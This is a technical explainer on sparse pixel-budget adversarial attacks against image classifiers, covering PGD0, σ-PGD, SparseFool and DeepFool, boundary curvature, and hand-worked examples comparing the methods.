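| S | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

PGD0 keeps S and P, and the new image is 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6. Pixel Q moved furthest, by 0.8, but clipping would reduce that to 0.1, so Q returns to its original value. The squared distance from y to the new image is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. An algorithm that picked the two largest movements first and clipped afterwards would have kept S and Q, giving a larger squared distance of 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.69.

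In a colour image, a pixel's gain is summed over its three colour channels, so the budget k counts pixels. A pixel that moves by 0.3 in each channel has a gain of 0.27 and ranks above one that moves by 0.5 in red alone, which has a gain of 0.25.

Sorting the gains finds the best set of k pixels without trying every set. This works even though the problem is not convex, because squared distance is a sum of separate terms, one per pixel. The network's loss is not a sum of this kind, so PGD0 is not guaranteed to find the k pixels that increase the loss the most, even though it solves the projection exactly.

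### What PGD loses in the l0 ball

PGD isn't guaranteed to find the highest loss of a neural network even in the l-infinity ball, though it has been reliable there in practice. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) note that PGD estimates robustness accurately for l-infinity and l2 changes but not for l0 changes, which they attribute to the discrete structure of the l0 ball.

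A convex set has exactly one closest point to any y, and projecting two points onto it never moves them further apart. Neither is true of the l0 ball. For example, with two black pixels and k = 1, the projection sends (0.51, 0.50) to (0.51, 0) but (0.50, 0.51) to (0, 0.51). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the outputs are 0.72 apart. If the step reaches (0.5, 0.5), the points (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally close, so the algorithm has to break the tie.

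The l0 ball also creates local maxima that a convex set wouldn't have. The linear classifier from the beginning has weights 3, 2 and 1, available ranges 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and k = 2. Its best attack changes the second and third pixels and gains 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5. Suppose the attack has instead pushed the first and second pixels to their limits, for a gain of 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9. Every nearby image in the ball changes only those two pixels, because touching the third would exceed the budget. None of these images is better, so the attack is at a local maximum. In a convex set, the straight line to a better image would also lie inside the set, and with a linear loss any small step along it would increase the gain.

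Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, argue that PGD0 is very likely to get stuck in such maxima. They also point out that the projection often pulls the update far from the gradient's direction. With k = 20 on CIFAR-10, the step can change all 1,024 pixels, and the projection then resets at least 1,004 of them.

The projected step never lowers the loss as estimated from the gradient, because the current image is always among the allowed ones, so the new image is at least as close to y as the current image is. But a newly chosen pixel may change from 0 to 1 in one step, far beyond the distance over which the gradient is accurate, so the real loss can fall. The attack should therefore test the image after every step and save any that the network misclassifies.

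### How the step size changes the ranking

Whether PGD0 escapes from a trap depends heavily on η. Consider a grey pixel that the step has moved a distance D from its original value, in a direction where its available range is r. Its gain is

φ = D² if D ≤ r

φ = D² − (D − r)² = 2Dr − r² if D > r

When nothing needs clipping, the gain is the squared movement and does not depend on the available range. When D is much larger than r, r² is negligible and the gain is close to 2Dr. On the first iteration, D is proportional to the derivative, so PGD0 with a very large step ranks pixels by derivative times available range. This ranking is exactly right for a linear classifier. Taylor JSMA uses the same range to correct its saliency map.

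The ranking changes in the three-pixel classifier, for example. Its weights add up to 6, so the first step moves the pixels by η/2, η/3 and η/6.

| Step size η | φ of pixel 1 | φ of pixel 2 | φ of pixel 3 | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 2.56 | 0.99 | 2 and 3 |
| 60 | 5.99 | 31.36 | 17.19 | 2 and 3 |

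With any step above about 3.5, the attack finds the best pair immediately. More iterations do not make up for a small step. At η = 0.06, the third pixel moves by 0.01, does not rank in the top two and is reset to its original value. This happens at every iteration, so the pixel never moves further than 0.01. The first pixel keeps its earlier movement and soon reaches its limit of 0.1, where its gain is 0.016, or 160 times that of the third pixel. The attack therefore stays with the first two pixels. On a linear loss, a small step would only slow PGD down in the l-infinity ball, but in PGD0 it changes which pixels are chosen.

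In general, a new pixel replaces an old one only if its change from a single step is larger than the old pixel's accumulated change. Zhong and Liu's successor to PGD0, sPGD, avoids this imbalance by keeping a running score for every pixel, including those it isn't currently changing.

With a huge step, by contrast, PGD0 practically chooses its pixels anew from the latest gradient. If the gradient moves pixels by 30, a change of at most 1 from earlier iterations barely affects the ranking. This works for a linear classifier, whose gradient never changes. In a network, whitening one pixel may flatten the loss there and make it steeper at another. With k = 1, the attack could then alternate between the two pixels forever. Very large steps also push nearly every value they keep to 0 or 1, so PGD0 can't find an attack that needs an intermediate colour.

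### Published step sizes and restarts

For adversarial training, Croce and Hein used a step size η of 30000/255, or about 117.6, with pixels between 0 and 1. η is the total movement across the whole image, so it is more useful to divide it by the number of values to get the average movement. The 2022 work by Croce and colleagues set η in proportion to the number of values.

| Use of PGD0 | Values in the image | η | Average movement per value |
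|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training (2019) | 784 | 117.6 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, training (2019) | 3,072 | 117.6 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, attack (2022) | 3,072 | 1,536 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, untargeted attack (2022) | 150,528 | 7,526 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, targeted attack (2022) | 150,528 | 3,763 | 0.025 |

The training step on CIFAR-10 falls between the two extremes. A colour value with an average derivative moves by 0.038 and normally needs no clipping. With ten times the average derivative, it moves by 0.38 and may or may not reach its limit. With thirty times the average, it moves by 1.15 and always reaches it. How much the available range affects the choice of pixels therefore depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the image. The same η moves MNIST pixels about four times as far because there are fewer of them.

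The CIFAR-10 attack from 2022 used a step 13 times larger than the training step. With that step, a colour value with only twice the average derivative moves by 1 on the first iteration, which is enough to reach its limit from any starting value. PGD0's ranking in that experiment must therefore have been much closer to derivative times range, and the two versions of PGD0 may well choose different pixels on the same image.

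The number of iterations varies just as much. Training used 40 iterations per image on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, both with k = 20. Croce and Hein measured robustness in 2019 with 20 iterations and 10 random restarts, whereas the 2022 work used 2,000 iterations, and 5,000 for targeted attacks.

The 2019 paper gives neither the step size for those robustness measurements nor the starting points of the restarts, so anyone reproducing the measurements has to choose both. Its formula starts at the original image, x⁽⁰⁾ = x. If all ten runs had started there, they would have produced the same result apart from ties, so the restarts must have introduced some randomness. They may have started from random colours at k random pixels. With a small step, this could affect the result, because the attack tends to keep the pixels it has already changed. With a large step, the random pixels matter mostly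 through their effect on the first gradient.

### One run for each k

PGD0 needs a new run for each budget k, so Croce and Hein ran it at ten values of k to trace how robust accuracy falls as k grows. On MNIST they used 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20, and on CIFAR-10 they used the same values but with 1 instead of 5. With 20 iterations and 10 restarts, each budget takes up to 200 gradient computations per image, so all ten take up to 2,000.

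PGD0 can give inconsistent results at different budgets. Any change to eight pixels is also allowed when k = 10, so the true robust accuracy can't rise with k. But PGD0 takes a different path for each budget, so it may break an image with eight pixels but fail with ten. Counting an image as broken at every budget from the smallest successful one upwards removes the inconsistency.

A successful run usually changes exactly k pixels, even if fewer would have been enough. The gradient is rarely zero, so after almost any step more than k pixels have a positive gain, and the projection keeps k of them. The exceptions are images where few pixels can move in the helpful direction. For example, a black pixel that the gradient pushes darker has a gain of zero, because clipping returns it to black.

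The number of changed pixels therefore reflects the attacker's choice of k more than any property of the image. Even if changing two pixels is enough to fool the network, a run at k = 10 will probably return an image with ten changed pixels. An attacker who wants a smaller change can search over k. If success at one k guaranteed success at every larger k, a binary search would need at most five runs to find the smallest successful budget between 1 and 20. Restoring pixels one at a time, as suggested for JSMA, would also undo some of the unnecessary changes. Neither method proves that the remaining set of changed pixels is the smallest possible.

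PGD0's fixed pixel budget is an advantage in adversarial training. PGD0 can keep raising the loss after the network misclassifies the image, whereas a minimum-norm attack would stop near the decision boundary.

### Adding limits on each pixel's change

A pixel that turns from grey to bright red is easy to spot, so Croce and Hein also wanted attacks that change only a few pixels, each by a moderate amount. The projection still works if every value has its own lower limit l and upper limit u, because its derivation doesn't depend on the limits being 0 and 1. The algorithm clips to the new limits, computes the gains and keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gains.

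Setting l = max(0, x − ε) and u = min(1, x + ε) limits each pixel's change to ε. With ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.5 can take values from 0.4 to 0.6. Most pixels then have the same maximum change, ε, so large and small steps tend to choose the same pixels, those with the steepest derivatives.

Croce and Hein object to a uniform limit because even a faint dot is visible in a clear sky. Their alternative, the σ-map, allows larger changes where the image already varies. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation over the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, and again over the pixel and its two vertical neighbours. σ is the square root of the smaller deviation. If the horizontal and vertical deviations are 0.09 and 0.25, σ is 0.3. If the image is flat in either direction, σ is 0 and the value cannot change. This protects areas of uniform colour and straight horizontal and vertical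 edges, where a stray pixel would stand out.

For a grey image, a pixel's value may change by at most κσ in either direction, where κ is a constant the attacker chooses. With κ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3, the limit is 0.24. Each pixel therefore has an ordinary lower and upper limit, so the projection is the same as before.

For a colour image, the three values of a pixel have to move together:

zᵢⱼ = (1 + λᵢ σᵢⱼ) xᵢⱼ, with −κ ≤ λᵢ ≤ κ

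A single number λᵢ makes the whole pixel brighter or darker, which roughly preserves its colour. The projection can no longer clip each colour separately. It finds the λᵢ that brings the pixel closest to yᵢ, which is

λᵢ = Σⱼ σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ (yᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ σᵢⱼ² xᵢⱼ²

and then clips this number so that it respects both κ and the box. Take a pixel with colours (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) and σ = 0.3 for each, and suppose the gradient step moves it to (0.8, 0.5, 0). The formula gives λ = 1.11. With κ = 0.4, this falls to 0.4, and the pixel becomes (0.56, 0.448, 0.224). The gradient step had removed all the blue, but the constrained pixel ends up with slightly more blue than before, because it can only get brighter as a whole. Its gain is 0.14 − 0.11 = 0.03. Each pixel's best value still doesn't depend on the other pixels, so keeping the k largest gains remains exact.

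Croce and Hein call this version σ-PGD. They compared it with the σ-map version of CornerSearch, their black-box attack, which tests single-pixel changes and then tries random combinations of the most effective ones. At the same κ, the changes from σ-PGD were easier to see. They say this is because σ-PGD always uses all k pixels and sometimes makes one pixel brighter and its neighbour darker to raise the loss further. Lowering κ from 0.8 to 0.6 on MNIST, or from 0.4 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, made the changes less visible, but the attack failed more often.

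## SparseFool: replacing the pixel count by an l1 problem on a flat boundary

Unlike PGD0, SparseFool needs no pixel budget. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and replaces that hard problem with an easier one. Modas and colleagues argue that the decision boundary bends very little near an ordinary image, so a flat surface approximates it well. The smallest l1 change that reaches that surface usually alters only a few values, and a simple procedure finds it. A fast l1 solver should therefore cause errors by changing few pixels.

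### Why an l1 problem gives few changes

Write c for the original class and a for a nearby wrong class. The boundary between them is the set of images where the two logits are equal. Let x_B be a point on that boundary close to the image x. If the boundary is flat around x_B, it is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat plane in a space with many dimensions:

w · (x′ − x_B) = 0

The vector w, called the normal, is at right angles to the hyperplane. Each entry is the weight of one value in the image: the rate at which raising that value closes the gap between the two logits. SparseFool then solves

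minimise ‖r‖₁ over r, subject to w · (x + r − x_B) = 0 and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

where r is the change to the image. The l1 distance has replaced the pixel count, and a linear equation has replaced the condition that the network must give a wrong answer.

An image with two values shows why this favours few changes. Suppose the values have weights 3 and 1, can change without limit, and need a total effect of 1.2 to reach the boundary.

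| How the change reaches the boundary | First value | Second value | l1 distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest l1 change | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Smallest l2 change | +0.36 | +0.12 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Half the effect from each value | +0.20 | +0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Lowering the first change by 0.01 reduces the effect by 0.03, and the second value has to move by 0.03 to compensate. Any shift towards the second value therefore increases the l1 distance, so the best l1 solution changes only the value with the largest weight. The l2 distance squares each change, so a small change to the second value adds very little to it, and the best l2 solution moves every value in proportion to its weight. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the smallest l1 change without limits alters one value, while the smallest l2 change alters nearly all of them.

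Limits on how far each value can move make the l1 solution less sparse. If the first value can rise by only 0.1, it contributes 0.3, and the second must contribute the remaining 0.9. In general, the best l1 solution moves values to their limits in order of weight, starting with the largest, and moves the last one only as far as needed. It changes few values when a handful of them have large weights and can move far, and many when the weights are all similar.

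Modas and colleagues rely on a general result that minimising l1 distance under linear constraints approximates the l0 solution and sometimes matches it exactly. For a flat boundary, the two solutions match if every value has the same available range, because the values with the largest weights then also have the largest possible effects. If the ranges differ, the l1 solution can change more values than necessary, because their selection depends only on weight.

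The convex hull that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out measures changes as fractions of the available range, which suggests a remedy. SparseFool could minimise the sum of these fractions instead of the plain l1 distance. It would then order the values by weight times range and reach the hyperplane with the fewest possible changed values.

### DeepFool

To find the boundary point x_B, SparseFool runs DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack for l2 distance that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in *DeepFool*. For a linear classifier with two classes, the nearest boundary point lies straight along the normal. If the correct class leads by g, the step is

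r = g × w / ‖w‖₂²

With g = 1.2 and weights 3 and 1, this gives the changes of 0.36 and 0.12 in the table.

A network isn't linear, so one such step usually lands near the boundary but not on it. DeepFool computes new derivatives at the new point and steps again until the label changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, suppose the input is a single value x, starting at 0, and the lead of the correct class is e⁻ˣ − 0.5. The lead starts at 0.5 and initially falls at a rate of 1, so the first step goes to x = 0.5. The next two steps reach 0.676 and 0.693. The boundary is at 0.6931, and further steps would get closer to it without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02, which takes x to 0.707, just past the boundary.

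With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the lead over that class by the length of the corresponding w, then steps towards the closest class. It isn't guaranteed to find the closest boundary point of a real network, but it gets close quickly. On a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's Euclidean length and took 1.1 seconds to compute. An older method based on general optimisation took over 50 seconds and produced changes of 2.4%. A single step along the signs of the gradient took 0.18 seconds but needed changes of 12%.

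Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a step for other distances. For lp distance, with q = p / (p − 1), each value changes by

rᵢ = g × |wᵢ|^(q−1) × sign(wᵢ) / Σ |wⱼ|^q

For p = 2 this is the ordinary step. For p = 4/3, q is 4, and the two changes in the example become 0.395 and 0.015. As p approaches 1, q grows without limit and the whole step goes to the value with the largest weight.

This l1 version suits a sparse attack when pixel values have no limits. In the VGG-16 experiment, clipping to valid colours cut its success rate from almost 100% to 13%, because the formula puts all the required change on one value at a time, even if that value can change only slightly before it leaves the valid range.

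The l1 step also suggests why clipping after every iteration didn't help. Suppose the step would raise a pixel above 1, and clipping stops it at 1. At the next iteration the same pixel probably still has the largest weight, so the formula raises it again and clipping cancels the whole step. The attack can repeat this forever without changing any other pixel.

### Solving the linear problem one value at a time

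SparseFool's inner procedure, which Modas and colleagues call LinearSolver, avoids this trap by keeping a list of values it has already used. It starts from the image, the boundary point and the normal, and repeats these steps:

1. Pick the value with the largest weight, ignoring its sign, among those not on the list.
2. Compute how far this value alone would have to move to reach the hyperplane.
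3. Move it that far, and clip the result to the valid range.
4. Add the value to the list.
5. Stop if the image is now on the hyperplane.

The table shows the solver's steps on four grey values, which start at 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and have weights 4, −3, 2 and 1. The changes to these values must have a total effect of 2.0 to reach the hyperplane.

| Step | Weight | Starting value | Change needed | Change after clipping | Effect still missing |
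|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.10 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.3 | −0.53 | −0.30 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0 |

The first two values end at 1 and 0, the third stops at 0.85, and the fourth never changes. The best l1 solution has this pattern, so the solver finds the exact optimum of the linear problem. If x_B is a valid image, the solver always succeeds, because at least one valid point lies on the hyperplane.

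The procedure takes little compute because it never evaluates the network. The weights stay fixed, so a program can sort them once and go through them in order, whereas JSMA needs new derivatives after every pair of pixels.

The solver treats each colour value separately. If a pixel's red value has a large weight and its green and blue values have small ones, the solver changes only the red value, although changing the other two as well would not raise the pixel count. SparseFool may therefore change more pixels than necessary. PGD0 avoids this problem by ranking whole pixels.

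### Repeating the approximation

The full attack wraps the solver in a loop:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image to find a boundary point x_B and a wrong class a.
2. Compute the normal at that point, w = ∇fₐ(x_B) − ∇f_c(x_B).
3. Run LinearSolver to get a new image.
4. Stop if the network now gives a wrong answer. Otherwise start again from the new image.

Modas (2022) derives the formula for w in his doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*. Near x_B, each logit is roughly its value at x_B plus its gradient times the distance moved. Setting the two logits equal gives

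fₐ(x_B) + ∇fₐ(x_B) · (x′ − x_B) = f_c(x_B) + ∇f_c(x_B) · (x′ − x_B)

Because x_B lies almost exactly on the boundary, fₐ(x_B) and f_c(x_B) are nearly equal and cancel, which leaves w · (x′ − x_B) = 0.

This approximation differs from DeepFool's mainly in where the derivatives are taken. DeepFool linearises the classifier at the current image and uses the result to estimate where the boundary is. SparseFool first moves to a point x_B on the boundary and then computes the boundary's direction there. The hyperplane is therefore accurate near x_B, even if the logits curve a good deal between x and x_B.

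In many cases, a single round left the image with its original label, although Modas and colleagues had expected one round to be enough. They explain that the boundary is only locally flat, so a change that carries the image out of the flat area can leave it on the original class's side. SparseFool therefore repeats the process, finding a new boundary point and normal from the changed image each time.

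This correction can change more pixels than necessary, because each round minimises the l1 distance from the current image and ignores the distance from the original. If the first round whitens ten pixels and the second changes five others that would have been enough by themselves, the attack still keeps all fifteen changes. The list of used values starts empty in every round, so a later round may move an earlier pixel back towards its original value, but the l1 objective does not favour doing so.

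DeepFool also uses l2 distance to choose which incorrect class to target, and the closest class may not be the one that requires changing the fewest pixels. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3. The w for class A has length 4, with one weight of 3.9, while the w for class B has a hundred weights of size 1 and a length of 10. DeepFool estimates the distances at 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/10 = 0.3, so it chooses class B, which requires changing at least three values. Class A would have required changing only one, provided that value could move by just over 0.5.

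SparseFool is therefore untargeted, and the wrong class it moves the image toward may change from round to round. An attacker can make it targeted by always finding the boundary with the same chosen class in the first step.

### Aiming beyond the boundary

SparseFool has one parameter, λ. The solver doesn't have to use the hyperplane through x_B. It can use a parallel one through a point further along the same line:

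x + λ(x_B − x), with λ ≥ 1

This multiplies the effect the solver must produce by λ. In the example with four values, λ = 1.5 raises it from 2.0 to 3.0. The first three values can contribute at most 0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.3, so the solver also raises the fourth by 0.7, changing four values instead of three. With λ = 2 the required effect would be 4.0, but the four values together can provide only 3.1. A real image has thousands of other values that can make up the difference.

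Modas and colleagues tried different values of λ on Inception v3 with 4,000 ImageNet photographs. Values close to 1 gave the sparsest changes, but the attack took more rounds and had a lower success rate. With higher values, the attack often needed only one round but changed more pixels. For their main experiments they used λ = 1 on MNIST and λ = 3 on CIFAR-10. The printed algorithm loops until the label changes, so a success rate below 100% implies a cap on the number of rounds. Anyone comparing results would need to know that cap.

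On CIFAR-10, Modas and colleagues got better results by setting λ = 3, which means aiming three times as far as the estimated boundary. If the boundary were a hyperplane, a margin like DeepFool's 2% would be enough to cross it, so the choice of λ also suggests that the flat approximation is inexact.

A large λ can make the attack change more pixels than necessary, because it checks the label only after the solver has finished. For example, the image may cross the real boundary after the fourth changed value, but the solver goes on to change ten more. Checking the label after every changed value would prevent this, but would require one evaluation of the network per value.

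### Limiting how far each value moves

Like PGD0's projection, the solver works with any lower and upper limits. Modas and colleagues use this to make the changes less visible by keeping every value within ±δ of the original, with δ measured on a scale of 0 to 255. Croce and Hein criticised this kind of uniform limit.

Modas and colleagues tested different limits δ on 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-101. Every attack succeeded, whatever the limit. Small limits forced the attack to change more pixels, but beyond about δ = 25 the number of changed pixels and the running time stayed almost constant. They conclude that a sparse attack doesn't need the full range of colours.

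That result is hard to reconcile with a flat boundary. In one run of the solver, every changed value except the last moves all the way to its limit. If a value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 255, it can move about 128 steps in a given direction on average, five times as far as under a limit of 25. On a true hyperplane, five times the movement has five times the effect, so removing the limit should cut the number of changed values to about a fifth or less. Since the number hardly changed, most of the extra movement must have had very little effect. Either the logits respond less and less as a value moves further, or the large changes take the image to where the first hyperplane no longer applies and later rounds have to change more pixels.

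### How flat the boundary is

The argument for SparseFool depends on measurements of curvature. A curve has curvature 1/R at a point if it bends there like a circle of radius R, so a straight line has curvature 0 and a circle of radius 0.1 has curvature 10. A boundary in a space of many dimensions can bend differently in each direction. Let F be the difference between the two logits and H the matrix of its second derivatives. Up to a sign convention, the curvature along a direction v of length 1 within the boundary is

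κ(v) = vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖₂

The principal curvatures are the values of κ along a special set of perpendicular directions, which includes the directions of strongest bending. The space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 dimensions, so there are 3,071 principal curvatures. Their average is the mean curvature.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), a group that included two of SparseFool's three inventors, measured these curvatures in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. For two CIFAR-10 networks, they computed the principal curvatures at the boundary point closest to each of 1,000 images. The large majority were close to zero, but a few directions had substantial positive or negative curvature.

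A boundary with low mean curvature can therefore still have sharp bends. If 3,000 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are 0, 35 are +10 and 36 are −10, the mean is about −0.003, but the boundary bends with a radius of 0.1 in 71 directions. A flat approximation would be justified only for an attack that never moved far along any of those directions.

Attacks tend to move along the directions in which the boundary is most curved. Fawzi and colleagues computed these directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary was also strongly curved along them near images they hadn't used. The directions looked like small striped patches. The researchers then measured what share of a change's length lay within the space spanned by the 200 most important directions. The share was 0.25 for random noise, close to the √(200 / 3,072) ≈ 0.26 expected by chance, but 0.64 and 0.60 for DeepFool's changes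 on two networks. Noise inside this space also caused far more errors than noise outside it.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, which Modas and colleagues cite in support of low curvature. For each class, they averaged the second derivatives at boundary points reached from many images and extracted the most curved directions. Moving images farther along one of these directions put more of them in the class. In one example, a deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes added is classified as a frog. Moving along the flat directions barely changed the class scores, so the boundary is flat mainly in the directions that affect the classifier's output least.

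Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied the curvature in more detail in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using up to ten boundary points for each of 50 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-50 with smooth activation functions. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. The boundary curved more within subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than within random subspaces. They say their method corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates, so the older figures may be inaccurate, but both studies find that curvature is associated with vulnerability.

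Most image classifiers use ReLUs, which aren't smooth. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, so its boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at edges. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines the curvature of such a boundary as the angle between neighbouring pieces. SparseFool's hyperplane matches the boundary exactly within the linear region around x_B. How well SparseFool works depends on how many edges the change crosses and how sharp they are.

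### Why a sparse change travels too far

The gap between the boundary and its tangent hyperplane at x_B is about κs²/2 after moving a distance s along the hyperplane in a direction with curvature κ, so moving ten times as far makes the gap a hundred times as large.

Sparse changes have to travel much further than the l2 changes that DeepFool finds. Suppose all n values in an image have weights of the same size and the boundary is a distance d away. An attack that changes only k of them must then move the image by

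d × √(n / k)

For an attack that changes 30 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is about ten times d. Real weights are uneven, so changing the values with the largest weights shortens the distance, but limits on the values counteract this.

Paiton and colleagues found that changes of Euclidean length 0.1 reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95% to 51%, so the boundary is often about 0.1 away. If the boundary has a curvature of 0.2 (a radius of 5), the gap between it and its flat approximation is only 0.001 over a distance of 0.1. Over a distance of 1, which a sparse change might travel, the gap grows to 0.1, as much as the whole distance to the boundary. The flat approximation can therefore be accurate for DeepFool's small changes but poor for SparseFool's larger ones.

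If the boundary bends towards the image, the attack crosses it early and changes more pixels than it needs to. If it bends away, the attack falls short and needs another round. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of normally trained networks bend away from the image on average. Fawzi and colleagues are less clear, because their text and one of their tables give opposite signs for the curvature. Bending away would explain why a single round so often fails and why λ has to be larger than 1. But both groups report averages over many principal, random or l2-adversarial directions, and the curvature may be different along the changes to a few pixels that SparseFool makes.

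*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that searching along the direction given by a linear approximation often produces an accurate estimate of the distance to the boundary, but that the region behind the boundary is far from a simple flat-sided shape. When the researchers drew straight lines between pairs of correctly classified ship images, 11% of the lines left the "ship" class, and they consider linear approximations of the boundary inadequate. A linear approximation can therefore be good enough to find x_B and still predict poorly where a long sparse change will end up.

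Adversarial training partly tests this explanation, because Paiton and colleagues found that it makes the boundary flatter. When Modas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on l-infinity attacks, the average time per image fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds, although the attack had to change more pixels. They attribute the speed to the flatter boundary, which the linear approximation fits better. This is plausible, but the number of rounds would be more direct evidence than the running time.

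Modas and colleagues acknowledge that SparseFool's solution is "often suboptimal", though it may be optimal when the image is very close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a much slower search that doesn't use gradients caused misclassifications by changing fewer pixels. They accept this in exchange for speed. Each round needs only one run of DeepFool, one normal vector and one pass through the sorted weights, even for a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

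## Two small classifiers attacked by all three methods

The attacks are easiest to compare on classifiers small enough to work through by hand. The two below are invented to show how the attacks work. They can't show which attack is better in general, since other numbers would favour a different attack. The first classifier is linear, and the attacks on it differ only in which pixels they choose. The second has a single pixel and a curved score, so the attacks differ only in how far they move that pixel.

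### A linear classifier with five pixels

The classifier has two classes and five grey pixels, a to e. The target's lead g is its logit minus the logit of the correct class:

g = 5a + 3b + 2c − 2.5d + e − 7.2

The image is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1), which gives g = −3. The attack has to make g positive.

| Pixel | Weight | Start | Helpful direction | Available range | Greatest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
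| a | 5 | 0.9 | up | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b | 3 | 0.2 | up | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| c | 2 | 0.5 | up | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| d | −2.5 | 0.8 | down | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| e | 1 | 0.1 | up | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No single pixel can produce a gain of more than 3, so the smallest successful attack changes two. The best pair is b and d, with a gain of 4.4. Pixel b also works with c (3.4) or e (3.3), but not with a (2.9), which has the largest weight.

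**JSMA.** Suppose the target's logit is g/2 and the other is −g/2, so the lead is g. In the map that raises pixels, a pair's score is then the square of half its summed weight. Pixels a and b score (8/2)² = 16, ahead of a and c with 12.25. JSMA turns a and b white, which raises the lead by 2.9 to −0.1. Of the remaining pairs, only c and e pass the sign conditions, because d's negative weight outweighs the weight of either c or e. JSMA turns c and e white as well, which raises the lead to 1.8. The attack succeeds with four pixels, twice as many as necessary.

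Either c or e would have been enough for the last step. The first choice was the larger mistake, because a is already nearly white and contributes only 0.5. Restoring pixels afterwards corrects both mistakes. Restoring a lowers the lead to 1.3, and then restoring e lowers it to 0.4, which leaves b and c as a two-pixel attack.

The version of JSMA that lowers pixels fails here. It lowers its best pair, d and e, which leaves the lead at −1.1, and no remaining pair meets its conditions. Maximal JSMA, which can raise or lower pixels at each step, makes the same four changes as the upward version because a and b still have the highest score at the start.

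**SparseFool.** DeepFool finds the boundary exactly because the classifier is linear, and its 2% margin raises the required effect from 3 to 3.06. LinearSolver then changes the pixels in decreasing order of absolute weight. Raising a to its limit contributes 0.5, and raising b to its limit contributes 2.4. The next pixel, d, only has to contribute the remaining 0.16, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.736. The lead is now 0.06, and the attack has changed three pixels.

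This is the right answer to the problem that SparseFool solves. Without the 2% margin, its changes have an l1 distance of 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.94. Reaching the boundary with b and d alone takes 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04, so SparseFool changes an extra pixel to save 0.10 of l1 distance. A proposition in *Mind the Box* implies that no change inside the box with an l1 distance below 0.94 can have the required effect of 3.

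Restoring pixels doesn't help this time, even though a smaller set of changes would also cause the error. The wrong class leads by only 0.06, so restoring any one of the three changed pixels removes the error.

The result also depends on λ. Up to about λ = 1.6, the solver changes the same three pixels and lowers d further. At λ = 3, the value Modas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the required effect is 9.18, but all five pixels together can produce only 6.8, so the solver moves every pixel to its limit and still falls short. As printed, LinearSolver loops until the image lies on the hyperplane, so a program needs an extra rule for this case. The five-pixel result has a lead of 3.8, which is large enough to allow several pixels to be restored. Restoring them in order of effect, smallest first, returns a, e and c to their original values and leaves only the best pair, b and d, changed.

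**PGD0.** The gradient of the loss is proportional to the weights, whose absolute values add up to 13.5. A step of size η therefore moves each pixel by η/13.5 times its weight. The table gives the projection's gain φ for k = 2 with a very small step of 0.01 times the weights (η = 0.135) and a very large step of 100 times the weights (η = 1,350).

| Pixel | φ, small step, first iteration | φ, small step, after a and b reach their limits | φ, large step, first iteration |
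|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 100 |
| b | 0.0009 | 0.69 | 479 |
| c | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 200 |
| d | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 399 |
| e | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 179 |

With the large step, PGD0 keeps the changes to pixels b and d, moves both to their limits and succeeds in one iteration with a lead of 1.4. With the small step, it keeps the changes to a and b instead. Pixel a reaches its limit after two iterations and b after 27, and the lead then stays at −0.1 however long the attack runs. At every iteration, d moves by 0.025 and the projection returns it to its original value.

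When the step is below about 0.149 times the weights (η ≈ 2.0), PGD0 selects pixels a and b, keeps them and fails. With a larger step, it selects b and d on the first iteration and succeeds. The threshold corresponds to an average movement of 0.40 per pixel. Croce and Hein's training steps were smaller and would fail on this example, while the larger step of the 2022 attack on CIFAR-10 would succeed. The threshold depends on these weights and ranges, so it doesn't apply to real images.

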